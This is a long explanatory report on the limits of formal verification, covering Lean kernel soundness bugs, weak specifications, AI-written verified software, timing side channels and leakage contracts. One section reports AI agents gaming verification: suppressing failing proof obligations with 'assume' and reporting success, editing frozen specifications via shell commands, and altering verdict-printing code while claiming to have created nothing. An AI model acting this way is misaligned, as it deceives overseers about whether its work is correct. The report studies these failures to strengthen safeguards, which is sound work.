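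The most serious error is accepting a forgery. Agreement on the test proofs shows that the C++ program rejects the forgeries in the test set, but an attacker would look for one outside it. The Lean program still helps, because a customer who doubts a reply can recheck its proof with that slower program and catch a forgery that only the C++ program accepts.

The software that makes the proofs has not been proved correct either. Its mistakes can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, just as a bad theorem prover can't harm someone who receives proof-carrying code. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean description of the protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

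The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, but most services run models in floating point. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its first choice at every position. A reply from the right model could therefore fail the strictest check. NaN caused a similar problem for the limiter, whose proof was also about whole numbers.

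### Faults in proof checkers

The theorem about FlashProve's Lean verifier depends on Lean's kernel, as do the proofs of Signal's encryption and the Riemann hypothesis. A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a proof of something false.

Soundness bugs rarely show up in ordinary testing. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that they tend to be in places where the developer never thought of the error, and so never wrote a test for it. In the summer of 2026 people started looking for them with AI, and Lean's developers had to fix several within about a month:

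| Fix released | Who found or exploited it | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes: comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Not comparator. The independent checker nanoda would, if up to date |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes: nanoda rejected both false proofs |
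| 21 August | Exploit by OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda, which had the same bug |

On 25 July Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and two checkers accepted it, Lean and a separate kernel written in Rust called nanoda. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

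skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the explanation by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura. The official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, which let a wrong name through. The proof put something in the unchecked part that nanoda's bug would let pass. nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so only people with an old copy were exposed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

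De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people have to keep both checkers up to date. Lean reports that, before a bug fix in August, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof because each failed to notice that a certain expression was malformed. That is harder to reconcile with the usual argument for cross-checking, that a mistake in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another.

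A third checker, also called Lean4Lean, probably didn't have that bug, but it did have the one from July, because its developer had ported the affected code from the official kernel. So having independently written checkers matters more than having many. Lean now runs more than a dozen checkers on a shared set of tests. They are written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

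The kernel also has its own trusted base. One of the August fixes was to the runtime, where a counter could overflow on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory and corrupt the kernel's memory. An attacker could use this to produce a false proof. Another fix replaced an old version of the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Checkers that don't use the runtime or that library were safe from both problems.

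A proof checker can itself be verified. Myreen (2019), in *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code*, presented a proof that links the rules of a theorem prover's logic to the roughly 7,000 x86 instructions that run it. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, has proved parts of a Lean kernel correct and found a soundness bug in the process. A proof about a checker must also be checked by some checker, but a mistake would survive only if the two had matching faults.

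Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which was used for seL4's proof.

How much these bugs matter depends on who writes the proof. The July bug could be triggered only by passing a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected it. A mathematician is very unlikely to do that by accident. seL4's developers could reasonably rank the checker among the least of their worries, since they wrote their own proofs and had no wish to exploit its bugs. However, an AI system that has to supply a proof before it may act could gain from such a bug.

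The damage from a kernel bug is at least easy to repair. Once the developers have fixed the bug, anyone can recheck the old proofs, and the false ones will fail.

### Reading the fine print

In *BP* (2018), Murray, who worked on seL4's proofs of secrecy, and the security researcher Paul van Oorschot call a proof's assumptions its fine print. They compare a proof to an insurance policy that doesn't pay out after a disaster because the holder never read the conditions. Reading a proof's assumptions can be a lot of work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

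They separate three kinds of assumption, and the faults above are easier to compare once sorted this way:

| Kind of assumption | Example | Who can make it true |
|---|---|---|
| About how people deploy the system | Chapar's network never drops or repeats a message | Whoever installs the system |
| About the machine and its surroundings | Lean's runtime reserves enough memory; PowerPC instructions accept any number | Nobody, by decree: someone has to check it |
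| About the attacker | An attacker can't measure how long an operation takes | Nobody |

The faults in lean-zip's archive code and CompCert's front end don't belong in the table. They didn't break an assumption of the proofs, because the proofs didn't cover that code. A user who hears that the compression library is verified probably thinks the proof covers its archive code.

seL4 had a fault of the second kind. In November 2012 Murray's team finished a proof, after 3.5 person-years, that the kernel can keep separate groups of programs from passing information to each other. When they wrote it up, they warned that a processor might have some extra storage that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear when it switches between programs. The proof would still hold, and one program could leave a message there for another. Within a month their colleague Anna Lyons found that seL4 had exactly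 this problem on the processor they had used for the proof. The model of the hardware left out a small piece of state, and the kernel didn't clear it.

The team had predicted this type of fault but hadn't found this instance, which shows that assumptions need to be tested as well as written down. They then used proof to search a detailed model of the processor for more such storage, but could find only storage that the model included.

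Murray and van Oorschot also point out that proofs affect the software itself. The secrecy proof assumes that the kernel doesn't deliver interrupts from devices, so drivers have to repeatedly check their devices for events. Many users can't accept that, and if they turn interrupts back on, the theorem no longer applies, even though the kernel may separate the programs' memory as well as before.

Tests of verified software suggest that when one of a proof's many assumptions fails, the proof's remaining value depends on which assumption it was. Bugs in CompCert's front end left its optimizations intact, and the developer could fix the bugs one at a time. A bug in Verdi's shim layer could lose data that the verified protocol had handled correctly. A soundness bug in the proof checker could in principle undermine any theorem, but only for someone who accepts a proof that exploits the bug.

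Over 15 years, people who looked hard for faults in verified software have fairly consistently found few or none in what the proofs covered. Most of the faults were at the edges of what was proved, in parsers, network code, runtimes and hardware descriptions. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty pieces were usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the systems trusted. Testers can therefore concentrate on a small amount of code, provided that somebody has identified those edges.

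### What the tests can't show about a better attacker

A test that finds no faults indicates roughly how often a program fails on inputs like the ones tested. If lean-zip's 106 million runs had been independent random samples, zero faults would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 35 million. That would reassure someone who compresses files, but the rate wouldn't apply to an attacker, who needs only one bad input and doesn't pick it at random.

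Random testing and a deliberate search for flaws can give very different results. In all their testing, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer, so a majority vote always identified the faulty one. Kumar's false proof, however, got through two separately written kernels by combining their bugs. Someone who knows about both bugs can do this on purpose, but random programs almost never do it.

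The testers' skill also limits what a test can find. Little Bird withstood a human team for six weeks in 2015. In 2026 a single AI agent found a fault in one weekend that had been in every version of Lean, and stronger models have since appeared. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the July bugs in Lean and nanoda were found so close together because models had just become good enough to find them. If he is right, such bugs had rarely been found before more because few people could find them than because few existed. Each fix reduces the number of bugs, but nobody knows how many remain.

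In the lean-zip test, Claude didn't know which code was verified, so it spread its 16 fuzzers over the whole library, including the parts where the proofs left nothing to find. A real attacker could read the list that developers of verified software are encouraged to publish of everything they trust without proof, then skip the verified code and attack only the rest.

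## Does the specification say what people want?

An attacker can also exploit verified code if its specification allows something the developers didn't intend. Such gaps are easy to leave, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of a test that runs a sorting program on random lists. It checks that the result r is in order, which means that for every position i before the last,

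r[i] ≤ r[i + 1]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the formula, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to compare. If the formula were the whole specification, this program would provably meet it.

The remedy is to require as well that the output rearranges the input, so that each number occurs equally often in both. It isn't enough for the same numbers to appear in both, because a program could then drop repeats. For the input 2, 1, 2, the conditions give these results:

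| Output | In order | Same numbers appear | Each appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2, 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For any list of numbers, only one output is both in order and a rearrangement of the input, because the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of those left, and so on.

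The specification still doesn't limit running time. A program could try every ordering until it found the right one, which for 20 different numbers could take 77 years at a billion orderings per second. And if customer records are sorted by age, customers of the same age may come out in any order, although the user may have wanted to keep them alphabetical.

"The program doesn't crash" is a much weaker specification than either condition on sorting. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers had AI agents repair 112 security bugs. Of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped a crash, a third failed the software maintainers' tests for the repair. One way to stop a crash in the programming language PHP is to raise an error whenever the input looks unusual, but this also breaks calls that PHP should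 handle. A no-crash theorem, like those Claude proved for open-source libraries, could hold for both this patch and a correct one.

Sometimes the request is ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that occur once (1, 3, 4). Both are easy to write as formulas, and a proof checker will accept a correct proof of either. Lahiri calls translating informal wishes into checkable formulas *intent formalization*, and he thinks the main difficulty is checking the translation, since only the user knows what the user meant.

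### Security software with every obligation proved

For most security software, a published standard defines the right behaviour. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes what happened when AI agents wrote such software in SPARK and proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations. Besides the two encryption schemes and SSH, the collection includes other cryptography and a chat client. Proofs of what the code computes cover only a few parts, such as the hash functions, and real faults remained elsewhere. The study describes four limits of the proofs:

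- **The agent misread the standard.** FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The routine's proofs ruled out only errors such as overflow, so they all succeeded, and the official test values for the smallest size came out right. The values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.
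- **Nobody had specified a rule of the protocol.** SSH computes each key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening handshake worked, because it doesn't use those keys. The fault appeared when the first encrypted packet came out wrong in a test against OpenSSH, the most widely used version of the program.
- **The solver couldn't finish.** It failed on two obligations, one about the positions of bytes and one about rearranging bits. The agent proved them in Isabelle instead, so here the limit lay in the tool rather than the code.
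- **The formulas couldn't express the property.** A correct encryption routine can reveal a key through its running time. The project tested for this but didn't prove that it can't happen.

A more detailed specification would not necessarily have caught the first two faults. If the agent had written its misreading of FrodoKEM into a formula, the code would have matched the formula. Two copies of the agent's SSH program would have computed the same wrong keys and so could still have communicated. OpenSSH revealed the mistake because other people had written it from the same standard.

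*The Prover Is the Judge* proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their prose. Formal standards can contain mistakes too. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers such as Z3, one definition has a misplaced parenthesis. Another, if taken literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

### Taking the specification from the code

Most ordinary software has no standard to follow. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) tried using the code as the specification instead, for the payment software in his own restaurant. The till, the card terminal and the payment company Finix have to agree on whether a customer has paid, although the till and the terminal can't communicate directly.

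AI agents turned the code into a model in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. From the code's comments and safeguards they extracted rules, such as that no successful charge may go unrecorded. A program called a model checker then explored every state the model could reach. Payments came out right on all the main paths, including when a customer tapped a card just as staff cancelled the sale. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures:

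1. Staff could cancel while the till was still asking Finix to create a charge. Finix might create it afterwards, and the customer could then pay for a sale that the till showed as cancelled.
2. If Finix reported a request as a duplicate and the till's next status check failed, the till declined the sale and kept no record for finding the charge later.
3. If only part of the amount was approved, the till could decline the sale without refunding that part, or mark the order as paid. In tests it accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order.
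4. If the database failed to save a recovery record, the sale got stuck.
5. If both the cancellation and the check after it missed a successful charge, the till confirmed the cancellation anyway.
6. When cancelling, the till could check the wrong charge, because it trusted the identifier in the cancellation reply over the one it already had.
7. After recovering a payment, the till saved it without Finix's identifier, which disabled a safeguard against recording it twice.

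Dubray reproduced three of these by running the unmodified code against an emulator of Finix. He reclassified the second gap after sending a duplicate request to Finix's sandbox, a version of its service for testing. The reply gave the charge's identifier in a different place from where the till looked for it, so the till never recognized a duplicate or reached the faulty recovery steps. It did save a recovery record, so the charge would not be lost, but the sale would wait for verification instead of completing at once.

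The emulator had not revealed this because the same author and AI models had written both it and the code, and it returned replies in the form the code expected. The sandbox may also differ from the live service, and the test didn't use a physical card terminal.

The code also didn't contain everything the owner wanted. An early version of the repair refunded customers automatically. Dubray ruled this out because the till has no separate refund permissions, so every employee would have been able to issue refunds. That restriction wasn't in the code, so no model built from the code could have included it.

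An AI model may also describe a different program from the one it was given. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of part of the database Etcd. Claude returned essentially the model from the research paper that introduced Etcd's protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such TLA+ models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. On Dubray's payment code, which is much smaller, Claude Fable 5 reproduced all 101 recorded steps of the program in every attempt. A recording is a good check on whether a model matches the code, but it can't show whether the code does what its owner wants.

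### Ways to test a specification

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, combined most of the known checks in one project. AI agents wrote the specifications, code and proofs for programs that check certificates from solvers such as Z3. A person stated the purpose and reviewed the specifications, but read none of the code or proofs.

A vacuity check asks whether a specification's assumptions can ever hold. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The tool had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). It declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. Asking for a single x that makes the assumption true would have exposed the problem. Such checks can miss other ways a specification can be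 trivially true, as when Moon and Varshney's policy covered a list of tool calls that was always empty.

Another check is to break a verified program on purpose and see whether its proof fails. If a sorting program drops an item and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. Philipp's agents altered code in the verified programs 492 times, and verification rejected 396 of the altered versions. Some of the altered versions that passed behaved exactly as before. But all six versions that a tester had altered by hand to print the wrong verdict also passed, because the specification covered the decision but not the message that reported it. One of the six printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected.

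Chaudhuri and colleagues put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and their system proved both versions insecure. Their security specification could therefore distinguish the correct code from those two faulty versions.

Lahiri describes a way to test a specification before anyone has written a program. The method takes inputs with known correct outputs, checks that the specification accepts them, then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. In one study, experts had given a strong rating to a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required only that every item in the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list always satisfied it. The automatic method caught this mistake and several others that the experts had missed.

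A completeness theorem can rule out programs that meet a specification by doing too little. Philipp proved that if a checker accepts a certificate, the formula is impossible to satisfy. A checker that rejects everything meets this specification, and so would one with a hidden trigger that makes it reject certain valid certificates. A completeness theorem would add that the checker accepts every valid certificate, but Philipp's project had only examples and benchmarks as evidence of this. Even with this theorem, a checker could secretly copy its input somewhere else.

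Known answers let us check a specification against something its author didn't write. Philipp's agents compared one specification with an existing solver on 958 small problems, and the two agreed on all of them. The FrodoKEM fault shows that known answers must cover each variant.

Independent authors and reviewers help if they don't share a misunderstanding like the one built into both Dubray's code and emulator. In Philipp's project, separate agents reviewed the specification of an intermediate language between Verus and Z3. Four of the six reviews found it faulty, although the automatic check used by the agents that produced it had reported complete success each time. In the fourth, the reviewer got the system to certify a false claim by using a name that two parts of the system interpreted differently. Philipp warns that nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so they may have missed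 the same things.

People may find examples easier to judge than formulas. In a study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers approved or rejected sample results chosen to expose ambiguity. One ambiguity was whether the common elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should include 2 twice. The developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with these examples and 40% of the time without them. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

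### Stopping agents from changing the question

An AI agent that can't prove a claim may weaken the claim. In the SPARK project, an agent used `assume` statements to suppress failing proof obligations and reported success. After the supervisor forbade this, the agent excluded code from proof in many places. Banning exclusions outright wasn't practical, because code for network connections has to be excluded.

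Philipp's later project "froze" specifications after review, so the agents writing the programs weren't supposed to be able to change them. To test the safeguards, Philipp tried known kinds of cheating:

| What the test tried to get past the safeguards | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Mismatch between a program's conditions and the solver's question | 39 | 0 |
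| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden step that skips a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the unverified code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The attacks did not break the verified checkers, but some got past the ordinary software that enforced the rules. For example, that software stopped agents from changing a frozen file with their editing tools but not with a shell command. The repaired safeguards stopped all of these attacks, but Philipp had designed the repairs with the same attacks in mind. An earlier test with AI agents as attackers ended when their safety training made them refuse, but one agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict while reporting that it had created nothing.

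Automatic checks can find many faults in a specification, but they can't prove that it expresses what people mean.

### Does writing a specification help?

Some people think writing a specification is itself a safeguard. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* argues that it forces people to name everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve. The company sells verification, but its researchers' examples support the point. Tolmach and Klaus list questions that someone has to answer before proving anything about a queue shared by several threads, such as whether memory can run out and which operations can't be interrupted. They also report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software tools, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

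June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped lead the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, are more worried. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. Some evidence supports them. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written Verus specifications.

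The two positions conflict less than they seem to because, as Keles points out, a bug report is easier to judge than a proof. AI-written specifications are therefore already useful for finding bugs, but a proof that a program meets one is weak evidence that no bugs remain unless somebody has checked the specification.

For explicit assumptions to help, someone also has to read them. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, has a team review and approve what the software should do before an agent writes code with a proof in Verus. This moves people's time from reading code to judging intent. Its developers have not yet measured how much time it saves or how many mistakes it prevents.

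Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that when existing code fails its proof, an organization has to either fix the code or weaken the specification until the code passes. A deadline can lead it to weaken even a carefully reviewed specification. Suppose a sorting routine drops repeated numbers, and its proof fails shortly before a release. Someone could relax the requirement that each number appear equally often in the input and output, and require only that the same numbers appear in both. The new requirement looks reasonable and the proof succeeds, but the routine still loses data. Sistany thinks such a change is harder to detect than a decision to ship a known bug, because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement.

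He recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code, and adopting that rule before the first deadline. This rule would be hard to apply well. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many ordinary changes to software also change its specification, and a reviewer has to pick out the harmful changes from the routine ones.

Strict review also doesn't help if the specification was wrong from the start. Sistany gives the example of a trust boundary, the line between the parts of a system that trust each other and everything else. If the designers draw it in the wrong place, a proof will show that the software enforces the wrong boundary. He still favours verification, partly because writing a specification makes designers draw that line explicitly and earlier than they otherwise would.

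## Timing leaks and hardware faults

A program can meet a carefully reviewed specification and still leak a secret through a side channel such as its running time, because most specifications cover what a program computes and not how long it takes.

Consider two ways to compare a 16-byte guess with a stored 16-byte password. An early-exit check stops at the first wrong byte:

```
for i from 0 to 15
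  if guess[i] ≠ password[i] then return false
return true
```

A full-length check always reads all 16 bytes:

```
d := 0
for i from 0 to 15
  d := d OR (guess[i] XOR password[i])
return (d = 0)
```

XOR gives 0 only if two bytes are equal, and OR keeps every 1 that has turned up so far, so d ends at 0 only if all the bytes match. Both programs meet the same specification:

the result is true if and only if guess[i] = password[i] for every i from 0 to 15

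An attacker who learns only whether a guess is correct may need 256¹⁶ guesses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The early-exit check also reveals, through its running time, how many leading bytes matched. The attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, and the correct one takes slightly longer because the program goes on to check the second. Repeating this for each byte takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Even if noise means each guess must be timed 1,000 times, the attack needs at most about four million measurements.

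The password check in the operating system Tenex had a similar flaw, but it leaked information through an error message instead of through timing. Lampson (1983) explains in *Hints for Computer System Design* that the check compared one character at a time and that Tenex notified a program of any reference to a missing page of memory. An attacker could place a guess so that its first character was the last one on a page and the next page was missing. If that character was wrong, Tenex reported a bad password. If it was right, the check moved on to the missing page and Tenex reported that error instead. Guessing an eight-character password one character at a time took about 512 tries on average, instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Tenex made users wait three seconds after a wrong password, but 512 such waits take less than half an hour.

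### Why refinement can lose a secret

Nobody can tell from a single run of the early-exit check that it leaks. Two rounds of the loop is a perfectly reasonable running time. The leak appears only in a comparison: with the same wrong guess, one password leads to one round and another leads to two. A secrecy requirement therefore has to mention two executions. For any guess g and any two passwords p and q that both differ from g, it might require

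time(g, p) = time(g, q)

Clarkson and Schneider called requirements on sets of executions *hyperproperties*. The best-known is noninterference, which in its simplest form requires that changing the secrets never changes what an outsider observes. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) contrasts hyperproperties with ordinary properties, such as never writing outside an array, which each execution satisfies or violates on its own.

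Refinement preserves ordinary properties because it only removes behaviours, but secrecy may depend on the behaviours it removes. In an example from *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), a program adds an arbitrary whole number y to a secret h and publishes the sum. Someone who sees 12 learns nothing certain about h, because any h could have produced 12 with a suitable y. An implementation that always chooses y = 0 refines this program, because the program allows that choice, but the implementation publishes h.

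Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1989, according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011). One remedy is to require that executions with the same public inputs look the same from outside. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) calls this observational determinism and notes that refinement preserves it. If every two executions in a set look alike, so do every two in any subset.

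Including timing in the specification is awkward for processors. Their instruction manuals deliberately leave open how many cycles an instruction takes so that engineers can build faster chips. A specification that fixed every cycle would describe only one design. A compiler that guarantees only correct results has similar freedom. It could replace a check that always runs to the end with one that stops at the first mismatch, since both return the same answer.

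### Assumptions that hardware broke

Cryptographers had long guarded against timing leaks by following three rules, which *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) sets out. A program must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or give a secret to an instruction whose running time varies. They called code that followed these rules "constant-time" and could prove that a program followed them.

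The rules depend on knowing what the hardware reveals. HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time, but on some processors it doesn't. In 2018 researchers announced two much larger problems, Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions along that path. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. A program could therefore leak data through instructions that, according to the processor's manual, it never executed. The proofs about constant-time programs were correct, but their machine model did not include these discarded instructions.

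Memory chips have broken a more basic assumption, that a location keeps its value until something writes to it. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as an electric charge and refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. When a program reads data, the chip opens a whole row of cells. Opening a row very often (RowHammer) or keeping it open for a long time (RowPress) can flip bits in the rows beside it. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated another effect, which travels along the columns. In tests on 216 ordinary DDR4 chips and four chips of a faster type, one row could disturb cells in as many as 3,072 others. A defence that protects only the nearest few rows would leave most of those rows exposed.

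The xv6 proof assumes that only code whose proof owns a memory location can change it. On a chip with these faults, a program that reads only its own memory might change a bit in the kernel's memory, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Contracts about what may leak

A leakage contract adds to a processor's description what an observer may learn from each instruction. Reineke's example is a small processor that divides in 32 clock cycles, or in 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Under a suitable contract, a division leaks whether its divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which it leaks only the number being divided would be wrong, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different amounts of time.

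Two proofs then meet at the contract:

- **The program.** Executions that differ only in their secrets leak the same sequence of items under the contract.
- **The processor.** If two executions leak the same items under the contract, and the processor's caches and predictors start in the same state, an attacker's observations are the same in both.

Together these imply that an attacker who watches the processor can't distinguish one secret from another. Suppose the contract allows branches and memory addresses to leak, but not the inputs of XOR and OR. The full-length password check satisfies this contract because its loop always runs 16 times and reads the same addresses. The early-exit check doesn't, because the number of times its loop runs depends on the password.

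Some timing leaks come entirely from the program. If a program waits one second when a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds when it is 0, no reasonable processor design can hide the bit.

Arm, Intel and RISC-V now offer instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they process, though on Arm and Intel chips programmers have to switch on a special mode first. Reineke thinks these guarantees fall short of full contracts, since they don't rule out timing variation caused by speculative execution. Stating precisely what the instructions guarantee is still an open problem.

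### Granite: proving a processor's timing

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that a processor design satisfies such a contract. Erbsen and Chlipala also worked on the lightbulb controller, whose proof covered what the processor did but not its timing. Granite's processor runs a subset of RISC-V, works on several instructions at once, predicts branches and handles interrupts. The attacker in the theorem can control the processor's input signals and watch its output signals in every clock cycle.

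The contract treats the program itself as public and allows these leaks:

| Instruction | What may leak |
|---|---|
| Add | Nothing about the numbers |
| Branch | Whether the program takes it |
| Load or store | The address, but not the data |
| Multiply | Whether either number is 0 |
| Change to certain interrupt settings | The new value |

Multiplication leaks something because a multiplier can finish early when one of the numbers is 0. The contract doesn't fix how long any instruction takes. What Lau and colleagues prove is that some function f exists such that, for every program, every set of inputs and every number of cycles,

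attacker's observations = f(public inputs, leaks the contract allows)

Since f never receives the secrets, they can affect the observations only through the permitted leaks. The proof has to supply an f, and Lau and colleagues use a second copy of the processor, the *shadow*, which runs on public data alone. Its data memory initially holds dummy values. Where the real processor's timing depends on data, the shadow gets the information it needs from the list of permitted leaks.

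Suppose the real processor multiplies 6 by 7. The shadow receives neither number, only the fact that neither is 0, so it multiplies two non-zero dummy values. Both multiplications take the same time. The proof shows that if the real processor and the shadow agree on everything that affects timing in one cycle, such as which stages are busy and what the branch predictor has recorded, they also agree in the next. If an engineer had added a shortcut for multiplying by 1, the two could take different times and the proof would fail.

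The same argument rules out leaks like Spectre, with no explicit mention of them. Under the contract, the shadow receives leaks only from instructions that the program actually executes. If a secret could affect timing through an instruction that the processor later discards, the shadow would have no leak from which to reproduce that timing.

Ordinary refinement wasn't enough to prevent leaks through interrupt timing. The manual lets a processor choose the instruction after which it responds to an interrupt. A processor that responded at once when a secret bit was 1 and waited when it was 0 would therefore refine the manual's description, even though its timing would leak the bit. Granite's theorem allows any choice that depends only on public information.

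The proof also revealed that Lau and colleagues had at first mistakenly left the interrupt settings out of the contract. One of these settings holds the address that the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret stored there would influence which instructions run next. Earlier work that proved RISC-V programs constant-time had the same mistake.

They then compiled an existing C program for the Salsa20 cipher with an ordinary compiler and ran a proven-correct checker on the machine code. The combined theorem is that the key and the message have no effect on the signals the attacker sees. The contract does not appear in the statement of this theorem, just as a middle layer does not appear in the final theorem of a chain of refinements, so a mistake in the contract could no longer undermine the guarantee.

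People still have to trust Rocq's kernel, the definition of what the attacker sees, the models of the memory system and the outside world, and a 200-line program that prints the design in a standard hardware language. The memory model is the weakest of these in practice. It allows response times to depend on addresses but not on the data stored there, and Lau and colleagues haven't proved that any actual cache behaves this way. The processor has a single core, and they haven't tested it as a physical chip. The theorem doesn't cover power use, radio emissions, timing differences within one clock cycle, or attackers who can touch the hardware.

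Commercial processors are much harder to verify. Reineke points out that their designs are secret and that current proof methods don't scale to them, probably not even for the companies that own the designs.

### Comparing models with chips

For commercial chips, people have to write a model from the outside and check it against the hardware. *Escaping the Quicksand*, a July 2026 draft by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, recommends writing specifications that a computer can use as a *test oracle*, so that a program can take a recording of what a system did and calculate whether the specification allows it. Engineers can then generate tests automatically, since nobody has to work out the right answers by hand.

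A litmus test is a small program that checks for one way a processor might see another's writes out of order. Suppose x and y start at 0, and one processor writes 1 to x and then 1 to y while another reads y and then x. If the second processor gets 1 for y but 0 for x, it has seen the writes out of order. Apple's M-series chips can run each thread under either of two sets of ordering rules, and Apple hasn't documented what happens when threads of both kinds share memory. Nagarajan (2026), in *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, proposed a rule for this case and ran 936 litmus tests on an M1 and an M2, 600 million times each. Neither chip did anything the rule forbids in these tests.

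In the same tests, one ordering that the rule doesn't require also held in all 600 million runs, but both chips occasionally broke it in runs about 40 times as long. Nagarajan had good reason to leave that ordering out of the model, because a proof that relied on it would have been wrong about both chips.

Reineke describes Revizor, a tool that tests real chips for leaks. It runs a program with pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract, and looks for differences that an attacker could see. This approach has uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

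Besides a processor, a chip contains network devices, memory controllers and other components with their own security settings. Their manuals can run to thousands of pages of prose. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2026) turned the security-related parts of eight such manuals into formal models. They then used a solver to search each model for a sequence of steps that broke a security rule, and tried some of the results on the real hardware.

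On the ThunderX-1, a server chip, the solver found that untrusted software could change the settings that were supposed to keep it out of protected memory. The manufacturer confirmed the flaw, which also affected its current network processors, and fixed it. The solver found a similar attack on the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, but the manual was wrong about the crucial step. The real chip ignored that step, so the attack failed.

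The dangerous mistake is the opposite one, where the manual describes a safe chip but the real chip is unsafe, because the solver would then find nothing to try. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and suggest testing the hardware randomly or proving that the chip's design refines the model. Usually only the manufacturer can supply such a proof.

### Does the list of physical effects end?

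People who want to use proofs to bound what AI does need to know whether they can deal with effects like timing leaks and hardware faults once and for all, or whether new ones will keep appearing. The answer is different for a chip's digital design than for the physics underneath it.

Spectre came from the chip's digital design, which engineers write down completely before anyone makes the chip. A theorem like Granite's can therefore cover every way a particular design could leak through its timing, including ways nobody has thought of, provided the memory model is accurate.

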